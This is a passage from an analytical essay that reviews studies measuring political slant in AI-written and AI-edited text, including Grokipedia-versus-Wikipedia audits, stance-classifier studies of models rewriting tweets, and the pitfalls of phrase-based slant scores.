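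A rightward average shift doesn't show that Grok prefers conservative outlets. If Grok ignored politics and replaced some of Wikipedia's sources with whatever a web search returned, the average would still move right if Wikipedia's sources lean further left than the search results. To test this, researchers could create a placebo by replacing the same number of references with randomly chosen search results on the same topic. Comparing the shifts for articles that started with left-leaning and right-leaning sources would also show whether Grokipedia narrows the differences between them.

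### More sources, and less reliable ones

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) covered 883,858 articles, nearly all of Grokipedia at its launch, and found that Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia. This seems to contradict the finding about references, but the paper counted total citations, and Grokipedia's articles were usually much longer. The most-edited Wikipedia articles are already long, so Grok lengthened them by only 22% on average, which was not enough to make up for having fewer references for the same amount of text.

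The study mainly measured how reliable the sources were. Wikipedia's editors keep a list that rates 880 frequently discussed websites. Sites rated "generally reliable" supplied 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while "generally unreliable" sites supplied 2.9% and 5.4%. At least one blacklisted source appeared in 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles and 5.5% of Grokipedia's. Part of that ninefold difference comes from article length, since an article with more citations has more chances to include a blacklisted source. Blacklisted sources made up 0.04% of all citations on Wikipedia and 0.1% on Grokipedia.

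The average reliability of cited sources could fall without any move to the left or right. Among the sites that Grokipedia cited and Wikipedia almost never did, the right-wing outlet Breitbart had 566 citations, but the Chinese state newspaper Global Times had 2,903.

The types of sources changed too. Among the 100 websites that each encyclopedia cited most, Wikipedia had 40 mainstream news outlets and two academic sites, while Grokipedia had 29 news outlets and 19 academic sites. If Grok relies more on scholarship than Wikipedia's editors do, that difference in preference would not cancel out in a score that compares the citations of paired articles. A measure that rates only news outlets avoids this problem, but it ignores scholarship. The evidence is mixed, because another study from 2025 found that Grokipedia relied less on peer-reviewed work. Part of the disagreement may arise because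 academic websites also host papers that nobody has reviewed.

Some of Grokipedia's sources can't sensibly be rated. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations between users of X, Musk's social network, and Grok itself. One is cited to support a sentence in the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. The user began that conversation by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

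### Why the studies give different answers

Other studies of Grokipedia have analyzed the text of its articles rather than their sources. In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on six divisive topics, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They used a program trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles to rate how left- or right-leaning each sentence was. Most articles in both encyclopedias leaned left, but Grokipedia was further right on all six topics, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Grokipedia also placed right-leaning sentences nearer the top of the page.

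This broadly agrees with the shift in cited news outlets, but it rests on six pairs of articles. The significance tests compared sentences, and sentences from the same article are not independent evidence. The program also seems to respond to subject matter. One Grokipedia sentence reports that 26 people died in the Sandy Hook school shooting and that the deaths renewed calls for federal action, and the program labelled it left-leaning. An article that covers more events can contain more such sentences without taking a side.

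In July 2026, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used four language models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) to rate articles about 1,394 government politicians from around the world on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. Of the ratings of Grokipedia articles, 39% indicated bias, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia. All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, but they differed greatly in strictness. Claude rated 15% of Grokipedia's articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 84% neutral. It is unclear how far such judges can be trusted, but their agreement on which encyclopedia is less neutral is some reassurance.

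The study then compared the ratings with experts' scores for the politicians' parties. Relative to Wikipedia, Grokipedia portrayed politicians 0.23 points more favourably for each standard deviation that their party stood further right on economics, and 0.17 points less favourably for each standard deviation that their party was more supportive of LGBT equality.

This is hard to reconcile with Koch and Posztos's suggestion that Grok writes about each American politician as that politician's supporters would. They also found no sign that Grokipedia favoured the politicians whom Musk had supported.

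The two studies are consistent for conservatives, since a biography in the voice of a conservative's supporters would be both right-leaning and flattering. They conflict over liberals, because if Grokipedia also wrote about liberals in the voice of their supporters, it should flatter them too. The studies may conflict because they measured different things. A biography that dwells critically on a liberal's most radical statements could score as left-leaning on Koch and Posztos's classifier, while a model judge would probably rate it as unfavourable. For example, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis, Grokipedia's introduction to the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal mentions the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state".

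The studies also examined different versions of Grokipedia, with the early studies using the launch version. For the 1,394 politicians in the July audit, the average article shrank from about 15,500 words in that version to 6,500 in the next. Findings from late 2025 about sources may therefore no longer hold for the same articles.

### How far Grokipedia's articles are rewrites

At launch, 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. The others were less similar to Wikipedia and often several times as long. Some still contained copied passages, including one with a typing error from Wikipedia, but many are better described as new articles on the same subject. For those articles, subtracting Wikipedia's score measures the difference between two encyclopedias, not the slant a model adds when it edits a text.

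The instructions that xAI gave Grok are not public either. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that the articles with and without the notice came from different prompts. The notice was missing from 93% of the articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial. A rightward shift in those articles' sources might come from Grok's default behavior or from an instruction to correct Wikipedia's supposed bias. Nobody outside xAI can distinguish the two, so the results are a poor guide to what Grok would do if a user asked it to tidy up an essay.

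Every citation measure also depends on judgements about the sources. The 2005 study used politicians' choices, and Mohammadi and Yasseri used data on who shares an outlet's stories. The reliability list is based on arguments among Wikipedia's editors, whose judgements a critic of Wikipedia has no reason to accept. Giving a whole outlet one rating is also crude, because Braghieri and colleagues found that most of the variation in slant is between articles from the same outlet. If Grok replaced a liberal column in the New York Times with a conservative one from the same paper, the citation score would not change.

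Grokipedia contains some true pairs of originals and rewrites. Each article with the notice has a public log of Grok's edits to Wikipedia's text, but Triedman and Mantzarlis did not collect these logs. Scoring the sources before and after each edit would avoid the problem of newly written articles, although few of the articles with logs are about controversial subjects.

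## What do stance classifiers find when models edit human writing?

Tsirtsis and colleagues used stance classifiers to score the same short texts before and after language models edited them. On most topics, the edits moved the texts towards one side, even though the researchers had told the models to preserve the writer's meaning.

The scores measure stance rather than slant, so someone still has to decide whether, for example, an edit that makes a post more favourable to gun control counts as a move to the left.

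### Scoring posts before and after editing

The study covers nine models. Eight have downloadable weights: two each from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, plus Mistral's Ministral 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. These eight have between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and most are small. The Llama models date from 2024. The ninth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is a commercial OpenAI model from 2026, and OpenAI has since released newer ones.

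The models did two tasks. In the first, an editing task, they improved tweets from 2016 about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In the second, which is closer to drafting, they turned single-sentence arguments from the web into social media posts on eight topics, including gun control, nuclear energy and the death penalty. Abortion appears in both sets, so there are 13 topics.

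A standing instruction told the models to make posts clear and concise while "keeping the user's voice and meaning". For the tweets, the request came in three versions, which asked the model to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging. Asking for a more engaging post comes close to asking for stronger language. Each model wrote five rewrites per request, or 15 for each tweet.

To score a text, a classifier first converts it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each topic, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the human texts labelled "in favour", and did the same for those labelled "against". If c₊ and c₋ are a new text's similarities to these two averages, its score is

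x = exp(c₊/T) / [exp(c₊/T) + exp(c₋/T)].

A text equally similar to both averages gets 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the text becomes more similar to the "in favour" average. The constant T controls how quickly the score rises. Five classifiers, each using a different embedding program, scored every text. The researchers averaged the five scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. The combined score classified about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments correctly.

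The bias of an edit is the rewrite's score minus the original's, y − x. This is the same subtraction as for added slant, but on a scale of stance. To average the biases, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model for each language model and topic:

y − x = μ + δ·(side of the original) + u(text) + v(request) + error.

Here μ is the average bias, and δ lets texts from the two sides shift by different amounts. The terms u and v account for repeated rewrites of the same original and repeated use of the same request. The study's conclusions concern μ, but δ would help show whether the edits also moved texts from the two sides closer together.

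### Which way the edits lean

When Gemma 3 12B improved the tweets, it moved them towards "in favour" on five of the six topics and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. All six shifts were statistically significant, and the other models mostly behaved similarly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) add in their summary for the public, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, that models pushed texts towards marijuana legalisation and gun control and away from the death penalty.

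Flip rates, the share of rewrites that the classifiers place on the opposite side from their originals, give a rough idea of the size of the slant. The table compares the rates for one of the most biased models and the commercial model. The last four topics come from the drafting task.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
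|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear energy | 27.3% | 0.5% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
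| Marijuana legalisation | 26.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flips far fewer texts than Gemma, but its flips are still lopsided on most topics. It was about 20 times as likely to flip a tweet against feminism as one in favour. The atheism exception doesn't hold for this model, whose few flips on that topic go mostly the other way.

Size doesn't explain the differences between models very well. The larger Llama and Gemma models flipped fewer anti-feminist tweets than the smaller ones, but Qwen3 32B flipped more than Qwen3 8B (36% against 30%). gpt-oss, with 20 billion parameters, flipped only 17% of these tweets, but it flipped 37% of arguments against gun control, the highest rate of any model.

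Many of these shifts would count as leftward in American politics, including those on abortion, climate change, feminism, gun control and the death penalty. But Gemma also made posts more favourable to Trump, nuclear energy and religion, which fits a leftward push less well. The models may also make posts more positive about whatever they discuss. That would increase support for both Clinton and Trump, and it would make posts about faith read as opposition to atheism. Political slant and positive tone probably both contribute, but the study can't separate them.

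The published examples suggest that some flips are real, since they include edits that clearly reverse the writer's position. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a tweet with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" into one with "#ProChoice". Ministral turned a sarcastic tweet about melting ice, tagged "#climatechangehoax", into an earnest call for climate action.

Other examples are harder to read as changes of opinion. One person joked that they had been asked so often whether they were going to be a vicar that they feared it might happen. In Gemma 3 27B's rewrite, the person asked for prayers instead, and the score on atheism fell from 0.23 to 0.06. The rewrite is more religious in tone, but neither version mentions atheism. The score measures how confidently the classifiers can assign a text to a side, so it can change when a post becomes more explicit even if the opinion stays the same.

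### How well a model's own opinions predict its edits

The correlation of 0.41 between a model's stated opinions and its edits comes from this study. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement about the topic, required it to begin with "Regarding [topic], I believe that", and scored the statements with the same classifiers. Each data point is one model on one topic.

This figure should be treated with caution for two reasons. It covers five models and six topics, and because the models behave alike, the 30 points carry less information than 30 independent ones would. The same classifiers also scored both the models' stated opinions and the apparent bias of their edits. If the classifiers tend to label machine-written prose on feminism as favourable, that error will raise both scores and so create some correlation by itself.

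Atheism is the more informative case, because a developer who checked only the stated opinions would have expected edits in its favour.

### Two filters on the data

Before measuring bias, the researchers sampled only originals that the classifiers had placed on the correct side, and kept only rewrites that stayed on that side.

The first filter removes difficult texts, such as ironic ones, and a model is probably most likely to misread those same texts. The study may therefore understate how often editing changes a writer's position. On feminism, the classifiers got about 18% of tweets wrong, so the filter removes a sizable share.

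It can also make scores shift when the rewrites don't change the stance. Suppose an anti-feminist tweet would score 0.45 if the classifiers made no errors. If chance lowers its score to 0.40, it stays in the sample, but if chance raises it to 0.55, it drops out. The remaining tweets therefore score too far towards their own side on average, and faithful paraphrases of them will score closer to the middle, which is the same regression to the mean as with phrase scores. The shifts on the two sides cancel in the average if the classifiers err equally on both, but if one side is harder to recognise, the remaining shift will look like a bias.

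Some of the flips may be classifier errors. For both tweets and arguments, Gemma 3 12B flipped the most on the two topics where the classifiers performed worst, by a measure that weights both sides equally. These were climate change and feminism for the tweets, and gun control and abortion for the arguments. Random mistakes could not produce 61% of flips in one direction and 0.4% in the other, but a tendency to classify polished prose as favourable could produce part of that gap.

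Sorting originals by their human labels and keeping all of them would avoid this problem. The labels already exist, so the reanalysis would be easy.

The practical reason for the second filter is that people are unlikely to post a rewrite that contradicts their views. That may be too optimistic, given how rarely the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment changed a model's text. The filter also affects the bias estimates. In an invented example, an original against a proposition scores 0.3, and its five rewrites score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the average bias is +0.16. The filter removes the two rewrites above 0.5, which reduces the average bias to zero.

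So this filter removes the largest shifts and should usually understate the bias. For Gemma 3 12B on feminism, it discards about six in ten rewrites of anti-feminist tweets. It would also distort an estimate of compression, because it discards exactly the rewrites that crossed the middle.

Tsirtsis and colleagues reran the analysis with the flipped rewrites included and reached similar conclusions. They also found that flips went disproportionately in the direction of each model's bias. These results answer the second objection well, since the filter evidently did not create the directions of the biases. They don't address the first, because the rerun still uses only originals that the classifiers had labeled correctly.

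To check the classifiers themselves, the researchers also added one of six political viewpoints to Gemma 3 12B's instructions, ranging from strong support for conservative views to strong support for liberal ones, and compared the results with those from the neutral instructions. As expected, more liberal instructions made the edits more favourable to Clinton and more critical of Trump, while increasingly conservative instructions weakened and then reversed the bias in favour of abortion.

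The classifiers can therefore detect a deliberate political change, at least in one model's edits of tweets. But this doesn't establish what score they would give an edit that left the politics unchanged. If they add 0.05 to the score of any text in a chatbot's style, they will do so under all seven sets of instructions, and the differences between instructions will look just as orderly. Placebo edits as thorough as the models' own could settle this. The researchers suggest using human participants to guard against the classifiers' mistakes.

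I don't think the sizes of the stance shifts are settled, but their directions on feminism, gun control and climate change are hard to explain away.

### From a single edit to a whole network

The study also models what happens when many people on a social network use the same editor. It describes the editor by the same linear formula that served earlier for compression,

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν,

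which pulls an opinion x towards the neutral point ν with strength 1 − m.

Separating the strength of an editor's pull from its neutral point matters because different editors can produce the same average shift. In a group whose average opinion is 0.4, an editor with a weak pull of 0.1 towards 0.9 shifts the average by 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05. An editor with a strong pull of 0.5 towards 0.5 produces the same shift, 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.05. In a group that averages 0.6, the first editor still raises the average, by 0.03, but the second lowers it by 0.05. Researchers could not predict this difference from the average shift in the first group alone.

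In the network model, people repeatedly adjust their opinions to what they read:

new opinion = λ·(starting opinion) + (1 − λ)·(average of neighbours' edited opinions).

The average gives more weight to neighbours with more influence, and λ measures stubbornness. The editor acts on every post in every round, like an extra neighbour who always holds the opinion ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the long-run shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

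(1 − λ) / [1 − m(1 − λ)].

With λ = 0.3, this factor is 1.9 for the editor with the weak pull and 1.1 for the one with the strong pull. Both start with a shift of 0.05, but the first eventually moves the group by about 0.09 and the second by 0.05. An editor with a weak pull toward a distant neutral point can therefore move the group more in the long run than one with a strong pull toward a nearby neutral point.

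Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on real networks, the main one with about 81,000 Twitter accounts and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight line with curves estimated from Gemma 3 12B's edits. When 60% of users adopted the editor, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the initial shift.

That figure is the maximum over many combinations of settings, and it is a ratio, so it can be large even when the initial shift is tiny. In the linear model, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so an amplification of nine would require people to give their own starting opinion only about a tenth of the weight. The curved maps may exceed this limit. More importantly, the simulation assumes that readers respond to a post's classifier score as they would to a neighbour's real opinion, and nobody has tested that on a platform.

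### A platform's instructions can set the direction

On real platforms, a model's edits depend on the platform's instructions as well as the model's own tendencies. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this with X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to other people's posts. They ran X's published instructions five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life tweets, then had GPT-5.4 judge the stance of the resulting 1,170 claims.

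When a tweet was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a tweet was pro-life, most claims supported it and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life tweet than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38 points).

The researchers traced this to a single instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. The task was commentary rather than editing, and the tweets are a decade old and cover a single issue. Still, the imbalance was in the opposite direction from the other models' edits of posts on abortion, so a result from a model with neutral instructions may not apply to a product built on that model.

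### Model edits beside human revisions

Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't compare the models with human editors, so their study can't show whether a person asked to polish the same tweets would have shifted them too. Abdulhai and colleagues did make that comparison, but without a stance classifier.

Their better-known result is a relative increase of nearly 70% in neutral essays on whether money leads to happiness. If 30 of every 100 essays in the control group were neutral (an invented figure), about 51 would be neutral among heavy users of the model. People used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now superseded, and GPT-4o classified each essay's stance.

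The researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups, then split the 55 who had the model by how they used it. The 28 light users wrote more than 60% of their text themselves or used the model only for information and advice, and 12 of them refused to let it write anything. The other 27 were heavy users, and the headline figure compares only them with the control group. Because they chose heavy use, they may already have differed from the controls despite the random assignment. Comparing all 55 with the 45 controls would be fairer, though the light users would dilute any effect. Heavy users also had the model generate much of the essay, so this is evidence about writing with a model more than about editing.

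The comparison with human revisions uses 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised a draft after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are small commercial models whose makers have since released newer ones. The human revisions are a more useful standard than the untouched drafts because they show what the writers themselves did with the feedback.

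The models changed much more of the wording than human revisers did. The researchers measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. Rozado used it for party phrases, but here it covers all words. Human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision. In the "minimal" condition, the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62.

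That last result is less damning than it sounds, because the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which few people would call a request for minimal edits.

The grammar condition needs a similar qualification. When asked only to revise for grammar, the models barely changed the essays' meaning, as measured by the distance between embeddings. Adding the expert's comments roughly tripled that distance, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that acted on them was arguably following instructions. The figures without comments are the relevant ones for someone who only wants their grammar corrected, and they are fairly reassuring.

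Abdulhai and colleagues report that models moved nearly all the essays' embeddings in the same direction, while human revisions moved them in many directions. They interpret the models' shift as a move towards supporting self-driving cars, and give examples in which a model strengthened the case for the technology or dropped a student's doubts.

But a common direction in an embedding could also reflect style. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used far more adjectives, which would make any set of essays more alike. They also used 37% to 54% more positive emotional words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. This somewhat supports the idea that editing makes text more upbeat and that a classifier might mistake the change for a new opinion.

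Nobody seems to have scored these essays for stance. Scoring each draft, its human revision and its model edits would show how much further the models moved the argument than its author did. The result would be narrow, since there are only 86 essays on one subject, but it would answer a question that the embeddings don't.

### When models write instead of editing

Other studies find political slant in text that models generated. They can't measure added slant because they don't compare a rewrite with its original, but they suggest how a model might introduce slant when it adds or omits material in a rewrite.

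Models sometimes invent details when they expand or summarise a text. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied Reddit, examined the political lean of such details in *Directional Hallucinations*. They had four models answer a question about each of 21,727 American news articles, using only the article. One program identified sentences that the article didn't support, and another classified those sentences as left- or right-leaning.

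The four models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and GPT-4o mini, all small and now superseded. Between 8% and 21% of their sentences were unsupported. Of those unsupported sentences, 67.5% were classified as left-leaning, and the share was still 63.2% when the article came from a right-leaning source. A model that writes fewer unsupported sentences will add less slant this way, whatever the direction.

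The classifier is the weak point. The researchers trained it on articles but applied it to single sentences, which contain far fewer clues. It labeled 53.4% of a balanced test set of articles as left-leaning, so that is a fairer baseline than 50%. The 65% it found for the models' invented sentences is still clearly higher, but nobody knows how often it would label an ordinary sentence with little political content as left-leaning. The models' supported sentences would be a natural control. If the classifier also labeled 65% of those as left-leaning, the result for the invented sentences would be unremarkable, but Wang and colleagues don't report that figure.

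A model can also misrepresent material it was supposed to reproduce. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, gave seven models ten interview statements at a time, with a varying mix of left- and right-leaning speakers, and asked for news articles. They told the models to quote the speakers without distorting their meaning. Across 10,850 articles, 33% to 38% of quotations reversed the speaker's position.

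Most of these flips cancel out, so the flip rate alone is not strong evidence of slant. For GPT-4o, about 52% of the flipped quotations turned a right-leaning speaker into a left-leaning one. If 35 of every 100 quotations flip, about 18 move from right to left and 17 from left to right. For a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share was 67%, or about 23 against 12 at the same flip rate. Both models are badly unreliable to a similar degree, but GPT-4o has hardly any lean, while the distilled model leans left.

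The set-up may have encouraged the problem, because the prompt described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral, and GPT-3.5 had written the interview statements. That prompt makes it less surprising that only 11% of articles were neutral on average, even when the speakers were evenly divided. The models, which also included GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5, are now old. I expect current ones to quote more accurately, but the study would be easy to repeat with them.

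Summaries come closest to rewriting. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, had four models summarise 20,344 news articles on issues such as abortion and immigration. Each model wrote a neutral summary, one from a Democratic viewpoint and one from a Republican viewpoint. The researchers then measured how well a classifier could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan kind:

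P = (success at telling Democratic from neutral) − (success at telling Republican from neutral).

A negative P means the neutral summaries look more like the Democratic ones. The average was negative on all five issues, from −2.05 percentage points on LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63 on gun control, where the most negative single value was −9.49. The models were LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and PaLM 2, all long superseded.

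The index never uses the original article. If an article already leans left, a faithful summary should resemble the Democratic version more closely than the Republican one. The same result would appear if the models wrote neutral summaries but exaggerated when imitating Republicans, since caricatures are easy to spot. Running the same classifier on the original articles would help distinguish slant the models added from slant that was already there.

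## When does a phrase score mistake a change of wording for a change of politics?

One party's favoured phrases appear in both human writing and the output of editing programs for many reasons besides politics, but a phrase score counts every use the same way. This matters more for rewrites than for newspapers, because a rewrite is meant to change the wording.

The table shows five invented edits that use real scored phrases. Gentzkow and Shapiro found some of the phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, and Wang and colleagues found the others in the 2021 Record. Each sentence belongs to an imagined longer text whose other scored phrases balance out, so removing a right-leaning phrase moves the score left.

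| Edit | Before | After | Phrase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| House style | The city should not hire illegal immigrants. | The city should not hire people who are in the country illegally. | Moves left |
| Reversed argument | An increase in the minimum wage would help poor people. | An increase in the minimum wage would harm poor people. | No change |
| Quotation | The senator attacked the "death tax", which few families pay. | The senator attacked the tax on inheritances, which few families pay. | Moves left |
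| Slogan | Black lives matter! The city must retrain its police now. | The city should retrain its police soon. | Moves right |
| Topic word | Filling my tank costs $70 a week. | At current gas prices, filling my tank costs $70 a week. | Moves right |

The minimum-wage edit is the only one that reverses the argument and the only one that leaves the score unchanged, because both versions contain "minimum wage" and "poor people", which leaned Democratic in 2005. A phrase score will make anyone who attacks a policy in its supporters' vocabulary look like a supporter.

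The house-style edit follows a rule that the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to many American outlets, adopted in 2013, when it banned "illegal immigrant" from its stylebook. According to The World (2016), AP's executive editor explained that "illegal" should describe only an action, such as living in a country illegally, not a person. A model that follows this rule removes a Republican phrase from every text that contains it, including texts that argue for deportation.

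Quotations can distort a phrase score because the quoted words are somebody else's. In the invented example, the writer disagrees with the senator, but the original still scores as right-leaning. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's audit, about 10% of the newspaper hits were inside quotations, but for "death tax" the share was 36%. A model that turns direct quotations into reported speech will delete many such phrases. Researchers can check for this effect by scoring the texts with and without quotations. They should report both results, because cutting one side's quotations can be a real political change.

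Rewording the slogan "Black lives matter" is a harder case. The writer's demand stays the same, and so does the stance, but the edit removes a signal of which movement the writer supports. Some writers would be glad to lose that signal and others would feel censored, but the score changes by the same amount for both.

A phrase score can mistake a change of wording for a change of politics when a model adds the name of a topic, such as "gas prices". That phrase was among the most Republican of 2021, probably because fuel was getting more expensive under a Democratic president, but the driver in the example blames nobody. Models often add such labels when someone asks for a clearer text or a headline, so this error may be common.

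### The *Chicago Defender* and the habits of a single editor

The *Chicago Defender*, the outlier that Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped, was a Black newspaper that often used the phrase "African American". Because that phrase strongly predicts liberal ideology in Congress, the *Defender* shows how far one topic phrase can push a score. It scored more than 13 standard deviations below the average newspaper, a gap of about 50 points of Bush vote share. Since the average newspaper scored only 47, the *Defender*'s score would imply that it wrote like a member of Congress from a place where Bush's vote share was zero or slightly negative.

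The *Defender* would have printed "African American" often whatever its politics, because of the people it wrote about, though it may well have been a liberal paper. In Congress, the phrase correlates with ideology partly because most members who represent large Black populations are Democrats. That reason doesn't apply to a newspaper or a student's essay on jazz.

A language model's wording habits can cause the same scoring error in text after text. Suppose a model treats "African American" as more formal than "Black" and makes the replacement whenever it polishes a text. Everything it edits about Black Americans will score further left, including a column by a Black conservative in favour of school vouchers. A model that made the opposite replacement would shift the scores of the same texts to the right.

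With newspapers, the researchers could drop the outlier. The other papers had many different copy desks, whose habits partly cancelled out. In a study of one model, a single editor handles every text, and its habits all push in the same direction. The average measured shift is then

political shift + h + noise,

where h is the effect of the model's fixed word preferences. The noise shrinks as the number of texts grows, but h doesn't. Suppose that the political shift is zero, h is −0.02, and the shifts of single texts have a standard deviation of 0.2 (all invented figures). With 100 texts the standard error is 0.02, and the result is unclear. With 10,000 texts it is 0.002, and the study will report a leftward shift ten standard errors from zero. The larger study is more confident and no more correct.

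A placebo edit that swaps in random synonyms won't reveal a model's consistent tendency to choose certain wordings, because the random swaps have no such tendency. Restricting the list to phrases that have substitutes won't remove the tendency's effect on the score either, since "African American" and "gas prices" both have substitutes. A better check is to drop one phrase at a time from the list and recompute the shift. If the shift disappears without "African American", the finding concerns one word choice. The researcher can also give the model texts with no political content, such as concert reviews. If the model makes the same replacement there, it is probably a general habit of style.

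### Can a change of name be political?

But changing what something is called can sway readers even when the argument stays the same, and parties choose their words with that in mind. The Republican staffer who described training members to say "death tax" explained that "estate tax" sounds as if it hits only the wealthy, while "death tax" sounds as if it hits everyone. Frank Luntz claimed in a memo on Social Security that two-thirds of Americans wanted to "personalize" the programme but only one-third wanted to "privatize" it.

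Consultants have an interest in believing that words matter, so independent evidence is more useful, and the best comes from the AP ban. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, Djourelova (2023) compared news outlets that had relied heavily on AP copy with those that had relied on it less, before and after the ban. An earlier version, *Media persuasion through slanted language*, reported that the number of articles mentioning "illegal immigrant" fell by 28% in the outlets that used AP, relative to the others.

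People whose local media followed the ban became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. The effect was larger among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants, possibly because these people had weaker opinions or less personal experience. Views on other issues didn't change, so a general drift to the left in AP's coverage is an unlikely explanation.

This is strong evidence about one term, but it may not apply to every phrase on a list of 1,000. In a 2007 survey experiment described by The Journalist's Resource, researchers swapped "illegal", "undocumented" and "unauthorized" in questions about immigrants' rights. The effect of the word depended on how the question framed the issue.

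Still, the AP case suggests that a house-style change can be more than a false alarm. AP gave a reason based on correct usage, but the new wording apparently changed opinions anyway. A model that applies the same rule to millions of texts could also change opinions, whatever its developer intended.

Gentzkow and Shapiro describe their index as measuring "language that would tend to sway readers to the right or to the left", which is a stricter standard than resemblance to a party's language. Swapping "death tax" for "estate tax" meets it fairly clearly, because the parties use rival names for the same thing and at least one of them chose its name to persuade. Democrats have no rival name for "gas prices", and an edit that adds the phrase mostly changes how explicitly the text names its subject.

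A study can call a shift slant if it comes from rival names for the same thing, provided that the study describes the shift accurately. It can say "the model replaced Republican terms with neutral ones", but not "the model made the texts more liberal", because that suggests a change of stance, which a phrase score cannot show. Shifts that come from topic words belong in a separate figure.

### Do weights from Congress work elsewhere?

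Even genuine party language may work differently outside Congress. In *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, Yan, Das and colleagues tested this with three collections of American political text: speeches in Congress from 2005 to 2014; articles from the liberal website Salon and the conservative website Townhall; and political pages from two online encyclopedias, the conservative Conservapedia and RationalWiki, which liberals created in response to it.

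A program was trained on the two-word phrases in one collection and tested on telling left-wing from right-wing texts in another, using only texts from the same year. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the program ranks a random right-wing text as more right-wing than a random left-wing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the encyclopedias |
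|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| The encyclopedias | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The program does well on the kind of text it learned from and much worse on everything else. Weights learned from congressional text are somewhat useful for opinion journalism but useless for the encyclopedias. A method designed to transfer learning between kinds of text raised the figure for training on Congress and testing on Salon and Townhall only from 0.67 to 0.69.

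That figure is less bad than it looks, because training on congressional speech works almost as well for news sites as training on other news sites does. When Yan and colleagues trained on one pair of news sites and tested on another, such as Breitbart and New York magazine, the AUC was only 0.70 to 0.73. The program evidently learns, in part, the style of particular publications.

Congressional phrases may measure slant better in news than in encyclopedias because journalists pick up politicians' phrases. Among new three-word phrases that appeared in both Congress and either Salon or Townhall within 50 days, the median phrase appeared in Congress six days earlier. Writers for the encyclopedia RationalWiki discuss conservative ideas to criticise them, so they probably use a lot of conservative vocabulary, which a phrase score could mistake for conservative politics.

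A further test suggests that the learning method wasn't to blame for the poor results. Yan and colleagues trained the program on a growing share of the Salon and Townhall articles, with and without the congressional speeches. Adding the speeches never improved the results, and it made them worse once the program had at least a tenth of the articles. If partisan language worked the same way in both places, the extra examples should have helped. In an earlier version of the paper, Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since legislators want to take positions on the record while news sites want something new to say.

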